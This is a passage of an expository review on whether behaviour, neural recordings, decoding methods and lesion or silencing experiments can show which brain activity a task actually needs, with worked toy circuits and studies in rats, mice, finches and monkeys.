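| 2 | 10 | 11 | off |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | on |

With the first code, the lamp copies the right-hand neuron, and silencing the left-hand one changes nothing. With the second code, the lamp is on when the two neurons differ. Silencing the left-hand neuron then leaves the lamp permanently on after the first flash, and silencing the right-hand one keeps it off. Both machines have the same four states and the same behaviour, but only the first has an incidental neuron.

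Moore also showed that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine, because the machine might behave like the odd-even one for a million flashes and then do something else. But if an investigator can restart the machine and knows that it has at most ten states, they can find the smallest equivalent machine by trying all 262,144 possible sequences of 18 steps. Nobody has a useful limit on the number of states in a brain.

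Artificial networks that learn the odd-even task differ in much the same way as these contrived examples. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks on the task, all of which reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of some internal units with activity from a different sequence and checked whether the output followed the new sequence. For this to work more than 90 per cent of the time, they had to replace the activity of at least two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to switch between rhythms also developed different internal mechanisms, depending on their initial connections. Silencing the parietal cortex in Arlt's mice showed that animals can differ in this way too.

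### Spare parts and hidden faults

Backup parts are especially hard to detect from outside because they keep behaviour the same when something else fails. If the toy circuit had a second relay beside the first, its behaviour would stay the same as long as either relay worked. Duplicates can also be hidden in linear systems. If two identical neurons receive the same input and the output depends on their sum, no input can make them differ, and the pair looks like one neuron from outside.

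A backup leaves no trace in the record of one healthy circuit, but enough failures across many circuits can reveal it. If each relay has a 10 per cent chance of breaking in any year, 10 per cent of the working circuits with one relay will stop each year. Among circuits with two, 1 per cent will stop in the first year and 2.6 per cent of the remainder in the second, and the rate will keep rising as more circuits come to depend on their last relay. An investigator who followed thousands of circuits could notice this pattern, but a single relay that wore out with age could produce the same one.

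A hidden process can also do harm. Kalman describes an analogue computer, which represents variables as voltages, with an unstable part that has no effect on the output. Small electrical disturbances in that part grow unnoticed until the voltage exceeds the range in which the components work properly, and then the whole computer fails. In another of Kalman's examples, a hidden variable grows about sevenfold per unit of time. If it started at a millionth of the computer's range, it would reach the limit after about seven units, and until then every test of the output would give perfect results. A process that has been incidental in every test so far may therefore still be able to stop the task from being performed.

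### What changes when the system is nonlinear

Brains are nonlinear. Many neurons, for example, don't fire until their input passes a threshold. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear version of the problem, but nonlinearity can make the inside easier to work out from behaviour.

Take a circuit with two threshold neurons whose output is

y = max(0, u − 1) + max(0, u − 3)

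The output stays at zero until the input reaches 1, then rises with a slope of 1 until the input reaches 3, and with a slope of 2 after that. Each bend marks the threshold of one neuron. The trick that turned x1 and x2 into z1 and z2 no longer works, because a neuron that carried a mixture of x1 and x2 would have to bend at both 1 and 3, and a neuron with a single threshold bends only once.

Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, proved a general result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. The inputs and outputs determine the connections, except that they don't reveal the order of the hidden units or distinguish strong connections into a unit and weak ones out of it from the reverse. The proof requires that every hidden unit connects to both input and output, that no unit duplicates another,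 and that no connection from the input to a hidden unit is inhibitory. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) discusses an earlier theorem by Charles Fefferman, which shows that another class of networks is unique in a similar sense under certain conditions.

The conditions assume the answer to most of what an investigator of incidental processes wants to know. A neuron with no effect on the output adds no bend to it, and two neurons with the same threshold produce only one bend between them. The theorems show that behaviour can reveal how a circuit works if the circuit contains nothing incidental or redundant, but it can't show that the circuit meets this condition.

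The method can still be useful where anatomists already know a lot about the circuit. In simulations, Bagherian and colleagues recovered most of a circuit's structure when there were about 500 possible connections and they knew which would excite and which would inhibit. Without that knowledge, the method failed. They then applied it to light responses from 14 cells of one type in the mouse retina. The fitted circuits included the pathways biologists expected and an unexpected one that experiments could look for. But these responses were spikes from the retina's output cells, only a few steps from the light, whereas a lever press comes after many more steps, with feedback between them.

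Investigators who can't identify the circuit can reasonably use the simplest one that fits to predict behaviour. But the brain's own circuit may be more complicated, because evolution had no obvious reason to remove every spare variable. Training many artificial networks doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on the same task often converge on effectively the same minimal solution. This is compatible with the variety that He and colleagues found, since networks can go through the same steps while spreading them over different numbers of units. But even if a hundred networks reach the same solution, the cause may be the training method rather than the demands of the task.

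### Timing, errors and learning

Behavioural data usually contain more than whether each answer was right, and the extra detail can rule out some of the candidates. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, played rats a 1.3-second series of randomly timed sounds, each from the left or the right and high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials the rats had to ignore pitch and turn towards the side that had played more sounds. In others they had to ignore the side and turn according to which pitch was more common.

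Pagan and colleagues proved that, under assumptions supported by recordings from rats and monkeys, any network that performs this task uses one or more of three mechanisms. In the first, the current rule changes how strongly a sound pushes neural activity directly towards one choice, so relevant and irrelevant sounds have different effects immediately. In the second, the rule changes the incoming signal in a way that affects the choice only after further processing. In the third, the rule changes the processing itself. With the second and third mechanisms, relevant and irrelevant sounds have the same effect at first, and the difference builds up gradually.

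An irrelevant sound just before the choice should therefore indicate which mechanism a rat relies on. It will have little influence if the rat uses the fast mechanism, but will count almost as much as a relevant sound if the rat uses a slow one. The rats all performed well, yet they differed in their behaviour and neural activity, and the two kinds of difference were related as the theory predicted. Averaging over the animals would have hidden this. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* notes that most studies do average over such differences and treat them as noise.

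Even this unusually rich set of behavioural data, with more than 120,000 trials for each of 20 rats, leaves alternatives open. The timing of a sound's effect separates the fast mechanism from the slow ones, but it helps much less to distinguish the two slow ones. That distinction matters for anatomy because if the rule changes the incoming signal, the change could happen outside the decision-making areas, whereas a change in the processing has to happen within them.

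To tell the x and z circuits apart by their errors, an investigator would need to know in advance how noisy a single neuron is. If random noise disturbs both neurons in the z circuit independently, with variance v in each, the output will fluctuate exactly as it would in the x circuit with noise of variance v/2 in x1.

How an animal learns a new task can reveal internal distinctions that the original task did not require. Suppose two rats have learned to press a lever when the number of flashes is odd. One has two internal states, for odd and even, while the other repeatedly counts from 0 to 3. The investigator then changes the rule so that a press earns food only after the third flash of every four. The rat that already counts to 3 only has to change which states lead to a press, while the other has to acquire new states. Quick learning would be evidence for the extra states, though the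 rat might be a quick learner in general. In Kalman's terms, the new task makes a previously unobservable difference observable.

Recording from inside a network can be a far more efficient way to identify its mechanism than observing its behaviour. He and colleagues compared a network of four noisy units with feedback to a chain in which signals travel only one way. If an investigator sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the two give the same probabilities, so no number of such trials will tell them apart. The researchers proved that, for any chosen delay, every network with feedback has a one-way counterpart that gives the same probabilities. This makes precise the "unfolding argument" about what behaviour can reveal about consciousness. But recording from one unit in the middle of the network reached odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording from all four units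 did so in about four trials.

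## Whether recordings can pick out the activity that matters

He and colleagues could tell their two networks apart in a few trials by recording internal activity, but they knew in advance what the two candidates were. Neuroscientists who record from a brain don't know the candidates in advance. They often begin by decoding information from neural activity, which works in many brain areas, including some whose activity the animal may not use.

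Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, explain how neural activity can carry information that the animal can't use. Suppose a neuron fires fewer spikes, and fires them sooner, when a light is green than when it is blue. An experimenter who knows when the light came on can work out the colour from the timing of the spikes. But the neurons that receive those spikes may have no separate signal for when the light came on, in which case they can use only the number of spikes.

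### Information that reflects the stimulus and guides the choice

Panzeri and colleagues propose that investigators look for *intersection information*, the information in neural activity that is about the stimulus and that the animal also uses to choose. Neural activity can make the choice more accurate only if it both reflects the stimulus and affects the choice.

Even activity that reflects both the stimulus and the choice may not help the animal do the task. Suppose a mouse ignores the light and alternates between left and right, and one of its neurons fires at four different rates, one for each combination of colour and upcoming choice. The firing rate reveals both perfectly, but the colour plays no part in the choice, so the intersection information is zero.

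*Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) gives a formula, in which S is the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice:

II(S; R; C) = min{ SI(C : {S; R}), SI(S : {R; C}) }

The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response both provide. The second is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice both provide. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* explains that taking the smaller of the two guarantees, among other things, that the result is zero when the response is unrelated to the stimulus.

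The measure depends heavily on the animal's mistakes. Suppose two stimuli are equally common and the animal chooses correctly on 80 per cent of trials. Neurons A and B also each indicate the correct stimulus on 80 per cent of trials. A's errors occur on exactly the same trials as the animal's, while B's errors are unrelated to the animal's.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stimulus | 80% of trials | 80% of trials |
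| Agrees with the choice | 100% of trials | 68% of trials |
| Information about the stimulus | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Intersection information | 0.28 bits | 0.10 bits |

Someone who decoded only the stimulus would rate the two neurons equally. Intersection information is higher for A, but it is above zero for B even if the animal never uses B, because B and the choice both depend on the stimulus. Investigators can guard against this by comparing trials with the same stimulus, which Panzeri and colleagues describe as the usual way to measure information about choice. On green trials alone, A still predicts the choice perfectly and B doesn't predict it at all.

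This precaution fails when one process is a good copy of another. In the toy circuit, the relay R and the monitor M both match the input and the output on every trial, so each has one bit of intersection information, the maximum. If the relay sometimes failed, the monitor would fail on the same trials. Panzeri and colleagues accept that a population with no causal role can inherit information from one that has a causal role. They use statistics to form hypotheses about which activity matters, and propose testing them by changing the activity.

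The distinction between carrying information and using it also applies to people. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* used magnetic recordings from outside the head to measure separately how the cortex encodes evidence and how that evidence affects a person's later estimate. It attributed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an earlier judgement, to selective use of information encoded in the parietal cortex.

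### Movements that the task does not require

Decoding is also hard to interpret because the things an experimenter wants to decode are usually correlated. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of collaborating laboratories. The probes picked up 621,733 units (single neurons or small clusters) in 279 brain areas, and the main analyses used 62,857 clearly separated neurons in 201 areas. A visual stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre.

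The mice were correct on about 81 per cent of trials, so an investigator who could decode only the mouse's choice would guess the side of the stimulus correctly just as often, even if the recorded area contained no visual signal. The stimulus also appeared on the same side 80 per cent of the time within blocks of 20 to 100 trials, so activity that reflected only the current block would allow almost equally good guesses. Meshulam and colleagues warn that some of the areas from which they decoded the stimulus may instead encode the choice or the block.

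They also tested single neurons by comparing trials that differed only in the side of the stimulus. In the first 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded differently to left and right, and even in the most responsive areas the share was no more than about 10 per cent. These figures may understate how many neurons can respond, since the stimulus may have fallen outside the part of the scene to which some neurons were sensitive. Testing neurons one at a time can also miss a weak signal spread across many of them. By contrast, activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain.

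Much of the remaining activity reflects movements that the task does not require, such as sniffing and whisking. *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (2019) reports that these *uninstructed movements* accounted for more of the activity across the cortex of mice than the task or the movements it required. This remained true as the mice learned the task. Averaging over many trials did not remove all of this activity, because some of the movements happened at the same point in every trial. Neurons with similar average activity often reflected quite different mixtures of movement and task.

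Mice also show movement-related activity when they have no task. Researchers recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of six mice that were free to run on a floating ball, mostly in the dark. Facial movements predicted 21 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity, or 31 per cent of the variance that was not random noise. Running speed, pupil size and whisking alone predicted 11 per cent. In three more mice, researchers recorded between 1,462 and 2,668 neurons across the forebrain and midbrain, and facial movements predicted about 22 per cent.

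When the researchers showed the mice pictures, the same neurons carried signals about both the pictures and the mice's movements. The two signals lay in almost entirely different directions of joint activity, like the idle direction in the z circuit. An investigator could therefore subtract most of the movement signal from the recordings, but could not remove it by discarding neurons.

An animal's performance may depend on uninstructed movements even though the experimenter did not ask for them, so the neural activity linked to them is not necessarily incidental, and it may not be right to subtract it. For example, a mouse may tense its shoulders before turning the wheel because this helps it to turn quickly. And if the mouse always twitched the same whiskers before choosing left, a statistical model could attribute a neuron's activity equally well to the twitch or the choice.

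Movement doesn't fully explain neural activity, however. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* describes a model that used both the task and the animal's movements to predict the activity of neurons in a frontal area of the mouse brain. The model predicted 33 per cent of the variance on trials that weren't used to fit it. The animals' posture and movements could not fully account for the neurons' signals about earlier trials.

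### Activity that cancels out before it reaches the muscles

Neurons in the motor cortex are active while an animal prepares a movement, even though its muscles are still. In 2014, Kaufman and colleagues proposed that the muscles stay still because each one responds to a weighted sum of many neurons' activity, and some changes in that activity leave the sum the same.

Suppose a muscle's drive is 2a + b, where a and b are the firing rates of two neurons. While the animal waits, a is 10 and b is 20, so the drive is 40. While it prepares to reach left, the rates might be 15 and 10, and while it prepares to reach right, 5 and 30. The drive is still 40 in both cases, so the arm stays still, but a recording of the two neurons would reveal which way the animal was about to reach. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves the drive unchanged, so this is called a change in an *output-null* direction.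 Raising both rates increases the drive, so it is a change in an *output-potent* direction.

Hennig and colleagues (2018) describe this kind of redundancy as ubiquitous in the brain. For example, when an animal has to judge an object's colour and ignore its orientation, many patterns of activity represent the same colour at different orientations, and the areas that use the colour respond to them all in the same way.

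Activity in an output-null direction can still be task-relevant. The idle direction in the z circuit never affected the output, but preparing a reach would be pointless if the prepared state had no effect on the later movement. A direction may also be null for one receiving area but not for another. If another area received a + b from the same two neurons, its input would be 30 while the animal waited, 25 before a left reach and 35 before a right one. To call activity incidental because it is output-null, an investigator would have to know everywhere the signals go and follow their effects until the task is over.

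### Fitting the behaviour first

Investigators often do not know the weights that connect neurons to muscles, so they have to find the relevant directions from the recordings. Choosing the patterns that account for most of the activity can miss these directions, because those patterns may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose three independent patterns account for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the variance, and only the third is related to arm movement. Keeping the two largest would preserve 90 per cent of the variance but lose all the information about arm movement.

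Two methods from the same group, PSID and its successor DPAD, avoid this by fitting the behaviour first. PSID can represent only linear relationships, while DPAD uses artificial neural networks and can represent nonlinear ones too. Sani, Pesaran and Shanechi (2024), in *Dissociative and prioritized modeling of behaviorally relevant neural dynamics*, describe DPAD with three equations, given here in slightly different notation:

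x_{t+1} = A(x_t) + K(n_t)
n_t = C(x_t) + error
b_t = D(x_t) + error

Here n is the recorded neural activity, b is the measured behaviour, and x is a short list of hidden variables that summarise the neural activity so far. The method learns the functions A, K, C and D. In the first stage, it finds hidden variables that predict behaviour as well as possible, then learns how they relate to the neural activity. An optional second stage adds more hidden variables to account for the neural activity that the first set leaves unexplained. Once trained, the model predicts the next moment of behaviour from past neural activity alone.

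Sani and colleagues first tested DPAD on simulated systems in which only some of the hidden variables affected behaviour. DPAD predicted behaviour as well as the true model did when it had only as many hidden variables as affected behaviour. They then applied it to recordings from four monkeys performing four tasks, three involving reaching and one involving eye movements. The nonlinear version predicted behaviour better than the linear one in every task.

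*BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) extends DPAD's approach by adding measured inputs, such as the position of a target on a screen. A model that leaves out an input may treat activity the input causes as generated by the recorded area itself. But a model that includes the input could predict the arm's movement from the target without using the neural activity at all. BRAID therefore first predicts the behaviour from the neural activity alone, and uses this prediction, instead of the actual behaviour, to find the relevant variables. This doesn't help with unmeasured inputs, such as signals from an area without electrodes.

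Which activity counts as relevant also depends on which behaviour the investigator measures. Hosseini and Shanechi (2025), in *Dynamical Modeling of Behaviorally Relevant Spatiotemporal Patterns in Neural Imaging Data*, apply two-stage learning to images of the whole upper surface of the mouse cortex. In one dataset the behaviour was 14 measurements from videos of the mice, and in another, with the same kind of task and images, it was the output of four sensors on the handles and drinking spouts. A method that has to predict the video measurements may count activity related to fidgeting as relevant, but it could treat much of that activity as left over if it only had to predict the sensor output.

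### Behavioural information in neurons that seemed to carry little

Researchers often leave out neurons whose firing is only weakly related to movement. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing unexpected complex encoding but simple decoding mechanisms in motor cortex*, argue that this discards useful information. They trained an artificial network, d-VAE, to divide each neuron's activity on each trial into a part relevant to the movement and a remainder. The relevant part had to resemble the original activity and predict the movement as well as possible.

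In recordings from the motor cortex of three monkeys making reaching movements, Li and colleagues found that neurons only weakly related to the movement contained a good deal of information about it, in a complicated nonlinear form that other activity had obscured. The small patterns that investigators usually discard as noise also contained such information and seemed to help with fine control of speed. After the relevant activity was separated from the rest, simple linear decoding worked about as well as nonlinear decoding. Li and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the motor cortex may use a linear readout, but it shows only that a linear readout would work.

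The researchers who tested d-VAE acknowledge that the true relevant signals are unknown, so they can't compare its result for a monkey with the correct answer. Instead, they checked that the relevant part predicts movement better than the original recording does and still resembles that recording, and that the remainder predicts very little. They also tested d-VAE on artificial data for which they knew the answer, and it recovered signals close to the true ones.

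The check on the remainder matters because a network trained to predict movement might add information about movement to neurons that had none. If it adds a false signal m to a neuron's relevant part, it must subtract m from the remainder, where a decoder might detect it, but a small m is hard to detect. For example, if a neuron's activity is pure noise with variance 1, and the network assigns it a relevant part equal to 0.1 × b, where b is the movement and also has variance 1, then the supposedly relevant part predicts the movement perfectly, while the remainder accounts for only about 1 per cent of the movement's variance.

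The check is stricter when it covers a whole population of neurons. If 100 neurons had the same false signal and their noise was independent, a decoder could combine their remainders to account for half of the movement's variance. Li and colleagues found little information in the remainders, so false signals on that scale are unlikely. A few neurons could still seem more informative than they are. The journal eLife, which published the work, rated the findings useful but the evidence incomplete.

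### A strong signal that did not drive choices

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can change any unit and observe the effect. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) trained a network of 50 units on a task in which each stimulus had a colour and a direction of motion. A cue indicated which feature the network should judge and which it should ignore.

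They then fitted a much smaller circuit to the network's activity and choices. The circuit had eight nodes, two each for the cue, colour, motion and choice, and they modelled the activity of each unit in the large network as a fixed mixture of the nodes' activity. Unlike most methods of finding patterns in recordings, this one let the nodes excite or inhibit one another, so the fitted circuit had to include a mechanism for producing the choice. The circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the network's activity. In it, the motion cue inhibited the colour nodes and the colour cue inhibited the motion nodes, which left the irrelevant signal too weak to affect the choice. When Langdon and Engel weakened the corresponding connections in the large network, colour began to influence its choices on motion trials, as the small circuit had predicted.

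They also trained a linear decoder to predict motion from the same network's activity. It found a strong motion signal even on trials when the network was supposed to ignore motion, as if the network had not suppressed it. This signal was present but did not drive the network's choices. Pushing the units' activity along the decoder's direction barely changed the choices, whereas an equally large push along the motion direction from the small circuit clearly shifted them.

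This may help settle a disagreement over whether the monkey prefrontal cortex suppresses the irrelevant feature. Earlier analyses of recordings from two monkeys doing the same task (727 neurons in one and 574 in the other) had found little suppression. Langdon and Engel fitted their small circuit to the same data and found clear suppression, much of which disappeared when they stopped the circuit's nodes from influencing one another. The recordings therefore contain both kinds of signal, and which one an investigator finds depends on the method.

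Langdon and Engel could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons, so they looked at the monkeys' mistakes. If suppression keeps the irrelevant feature from affecting the choice, it should be weaker when the monkey chooses wrongly. They tested this on trials where colour and motion indicated opposite choices, since a mistake there is more likely to come from judging the wrong feature than from a lapse of attention. Suppression was weaker on the wrong choices in both monkeys. This supports their account, but it is the same kind of evidence that favoured neuron A over neuron B. If another area did the suppressing and the prefrontal cortex only received the result, the recordings could look the same.

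### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

PSID, DPAD and d-VAE all treat activity as "behaviourally relevant" if it helps to predict a measured behaviour. Activity can do this without causing the behaviour, as the monitor in the toy circuit shows. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues add in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) that an area's activity may reflect an intermediate result that only happens to correlate with what the investigator wants to decode.

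Neural activity can also cause behavior without predicting it. Suppose a monkey has to hold its hand still while a machine pushes it with a varying force d, and some neurons produce an opposing force of exactly −d. The hand's position never varies, so the neurons' activity cannot predict any change in it. If an experimenter silenced these neurons, the hand would move with every push. A method that looked for activity related to the hand's position would class them as irrelevant because they cancel the force completely.

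Supporters of these methods reply that they do not claim to have found causes. Li and colleagues state that they use "relevant" and "irrelevant" only with respect to the variables they measured. Supporters also argue that prediction is enough for some purposes. A device that lets a paralysed person move a cursor has to predict the intended movement, whether or not the activity it uses would have caused that movement. A third reply is that measuring more of the behaviour can reveal missed causes. In the example of the hand, recording the force in the monkey's muscles would reveal what the neurons were doing.

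Timing also helps, since activity that only follows a movement can't have caused it, and Sani and colleagues predict behaviour from earlier activity. But a copy of a motor command can also precede the movement without causing it, so timing can't rule out all incidental activity.

The most persuasive reply is that these methods narrow the search. A recording of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 independent directions of activity, far too many to test one by one, and a good model may reduce them to a handful. This is a strong reason to use the methods before an experiment, but the experiment is still needed because the handful may include directions that only copy the activity the task needs, and may leave out causes that didn't vary during the recording.

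Perturbing neural activity can distinguish activity that causes the choice from activity that only copies the signal. Suppose an experimenter made neuron A signal "green" while the light was blue. The animal should choose green more often if it uses A, but its choices would stay the same if A were only a copy, like the monitor. The experimenter should also compare the effect with that of an equally large perturbation in another direction, as Langdon and Engel did, because any strong enough disturbance might affect the choice.

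Pushing activity along a chosen direction in a living brain requires controlling many neurons at once, at rates they would normally reach, and small errors in the direction of the push can make the result hard to interpret. If the direction a decoder finds is at 80 degrees to the one the animal uses, a push along the first also moves activity along the second by 17 per cent as much. A weak effect on behaviour could then mean that the decoder's direction has a small role of its own, or only that the push also moved activity along the direction the animal uses.

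## What silencing or destroying tissue shows

Experimenters can rarely shift a living brain's activity in one chosen direction, but they can fairly easily silence or destroy a piece of tissue. If an animal then fails at a task it normally performs, they usually conclude that the task needs that tissue. This assumes that the rest of the brain kept working as before. If silencing area X also disturbed area Y, the task may need only Y. If the animal still performs the task, they usually conclude that the tissue is incidental, which assumes that no other tissue took over its function.

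Physiologists were already arguing over such conclusions in 1881, according to *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023). At a congress in London, Goltz exhibited a dog that could walk and avoid obstacles after losing large parts of its cortex. Ferrier exhibited a monkey that was severely paralysed on one side after a small lesion to its motor cortex. Ferrier won the debate, partly because Goltz's lesions turned out to be smaller than expected. Yet later experimenters found that rats, cats and dogs keep a surprising range of movements even without a cortex, whereas damage to the motor cortex usually leaves people with lasting weakness or paralysis. Anatomy may explain some of the difference. In monkeys and humans, the motor cortex connects directly to the spinal neurons that drive the hand muscles, but in rats and cats it mostly does not.

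### A skill that survives the loss of motor cortex

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. With practice, each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements that produced the right interval. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides of the brain. The rats performed their old sequences on their first day back at the task. In a lecture on this work, *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, Ölveczky (2015) reported a significant effect in only one of 11 rats.

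Another 11 rats lost their motor cortex before training. Unlike 15 intact rats, they never learned the precise sequences. The motor cortex was therefore needed to learn the skill but incidental to performing it. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex "tutors" circuits deeper in the brain, which can then work without it.

Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, tested how the skill depends on signals to the striatum, a structure below the cortex that helps to control movement. The striatum receives signals from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. Silencing the neurons that connect the motor cortex to the striatum prevented rats from learning such a skill but did not affect rats that had already learned it. Silencing the neurons that connect the thalamus to the striatum made trained rats lose their individual sequences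 and go back to pressing the lever as untrained rats do, and they could not relearn the skill.

Some trained movements need the motor cortex. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, mice trained to reach for a food pellet could neither start nor complete the reach when researchers silenced their cortex with light. The paper suggests that the cortex is needed for precise interaction with objects, while the lever task mainly requires timing an interval. The one rat that Kawai's lesions impaired was also the only one that made precise movements to the lever, which fits this explanation. Whether a movement needs the motor cortex can also depend on what else the animal has learned. Mizes, Escola and Olveczky (2024) found that movement sequences survived motor cortex lesions if rats had learned only those sequences, but were vulnerable if the rats had also practised a task guided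 by cues.

Predictable conditions can also hide a brain area's contribution to a task. Lopes and colleagues had rats cross an obstacle course, and by many measures those without a motor cortex did as well as intact rats. But they coped clearly worse when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed. An investigator who averaged over hundreds of ordinary crossings could easily have missed this difference and called the motor cortex incidental to the task.

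### Silencing one area can disable another

Silencing a rat's motor cortex for an hour disrupts its performance of the lever task, even though rats can perform the task without a motor cortex. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. The drug reached far less tissue than the earlier lesions had removed, yet the rats' movements became disordered and their success rate fell sharply. The lowest dose severely impaired one rat, but when the researchers later destroyed its motor cortex and tested it again ten days afterwards, it performed normally.

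Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even though the same stimulation caused no visible movement in a resting rat. A sudden rise or fall in motor cortex activity was apparently enough to disrupt circuits that could work without any input from it.

Otchy and colleagues could not observe those circuits directly in rats because nobody had mapped them well enough, so they turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better known. A small area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which sang normally when they began to sing again two days later. Five others sang within about 20 minutes of receiving muscimol in Nif, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults that have lost HVC. Injections slightly above Nif, and so closer to HVC,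 had no effect, so the abnormal songs are unlikely to have come from the drug leaking into HVC.

In a further experiment, the researchers recorded from HVC while using an electric current to destroy Nif on one side of the brain. They analysed the four birds, out of 11, that had lost more than 80 per cent of it. Activity in HVC fell at once and then recovered over several hours. The birds started singing again after about 1.3 hours, and at first some of their songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing had largely returned. The more of Nif the current destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed, so the current itself probably did not cause the change.

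A simplified version of their computer model shows how an area can recover without relearning anything. Suppose each HVC neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units, and it receives 7 from the previous neuron in a chain and a steady 4 from Nif. Without Nif it receives only 7, and the song stops. If each neuron then lowers its threshold to 6, the 7 units are enough to make it fire, and the song resumes. The connections between HVC neurons set the order of the song throughout, and Nif only kept those neurons close enough to their threshold for the chain to run.

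This account is more convincing because the animals did not practise during their recovery, when they could have learned to use another circuit. The birds with lesions on both sides did not sing, and the rats had no access to the task. Both recovered the same individual patterns as before. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports a later experiment on four finches, which also suggests that Nif does not direct the song from moment to moment. Brief light stimulation of Nif's connections in HVC did not measurably change the part of the song the birds were singing.

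Lesions can mislead in a similar way when they cut nerve fibres that pass through the tissue. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes work on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes. Monkeys that lost it by suction had trouble when the experimenter reversed which object earned a reward. A toxin that kills the area's neurons but spares passing fibres caused no such trouble. The trouble returned when the researchers removed only a small strip of the area, chosen to cut those fibres. For this task, the monkeys had needed the fibres passing through the area rather than the area itself.

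### A strong decision signal and a missing effect

The lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, became central to theories of decision-making because of recordings from its neurons. When a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction by looking at one of two targets, many LIP neurons gradually increase their firing before the monkey looks at the target they respond to. Their firing increases faster when the motion is clearer, as if they were adding up evidence.

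Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with the motion-sensitive area MT in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. On trials with the same stimulus, the firing of single neurons predicted the monkey's choice with an average score of 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT, where 0.5 is chance. They then silenced one area at a time in two monkeys by injecting muscimol, and used electrodes a millimetre away to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing.

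| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction of choice | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

The monkeys needed MT for the motion task, even though its activity was more weakly linked to their choices than LIP's. When Katz and colleagues moved the motion to a part of the screen that the silenced MT neurons did not cover, performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy or inattentive. Silencing LIP did affect another task, in which the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often.

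Silencing LIP had no significant effect on sensitivity, but the statistics that Katz and colleagues report are roughly compatible with a true loss of up to about 9 per cent. They are not compatible with a loss close to the one from silencing MT. To test whether the LIP in the other hemisphere had taken over, they ran six more sessions with both targets on the side that the silenced LIP covers, and still found no clear impairment. If the brain had been gradually adapting, performance might have changed over the course of a session, but it did not. They concluded that LIP's signals did not appear critical to these decisions and might be feedback from elsewhere.

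In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues suspected that these experiments had silenced too little of LIP. They mapped the neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and found them spread over six to ten millimetres from front to back. They then silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two flashes came first.

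In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they chose correctly on about 60 per cent of trials when that target was correct and on 80 to 100 per cent when the other was. The bias faded and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Two monkeys tested at the end of a session still preferred treats on the unaffected side, so they had adapted to the task without recovering in general.

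An average over a long session can hide such an effect. Suppose silencing lowers accuracy for one target by 25 percentage points at first, and the loss shrinks steadily to zero by trial 500. The average loss is 12.5 points over those 500 trials, but only about 4 over a session of 1,500. If the animal adapted in earlier sessions, the average may be even smaller.

This doesn't fully explain Katz's result, since Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and across sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections allowed neighbouring LIP neurons to compensate faster, and that the highly visible motion in Katz's task gave monkeys little reason to add up evidence over time. The second suggestion is harder to accept as a general explanation because Katz and colleagues also found no disruption with the moving dots used in earlier studies.

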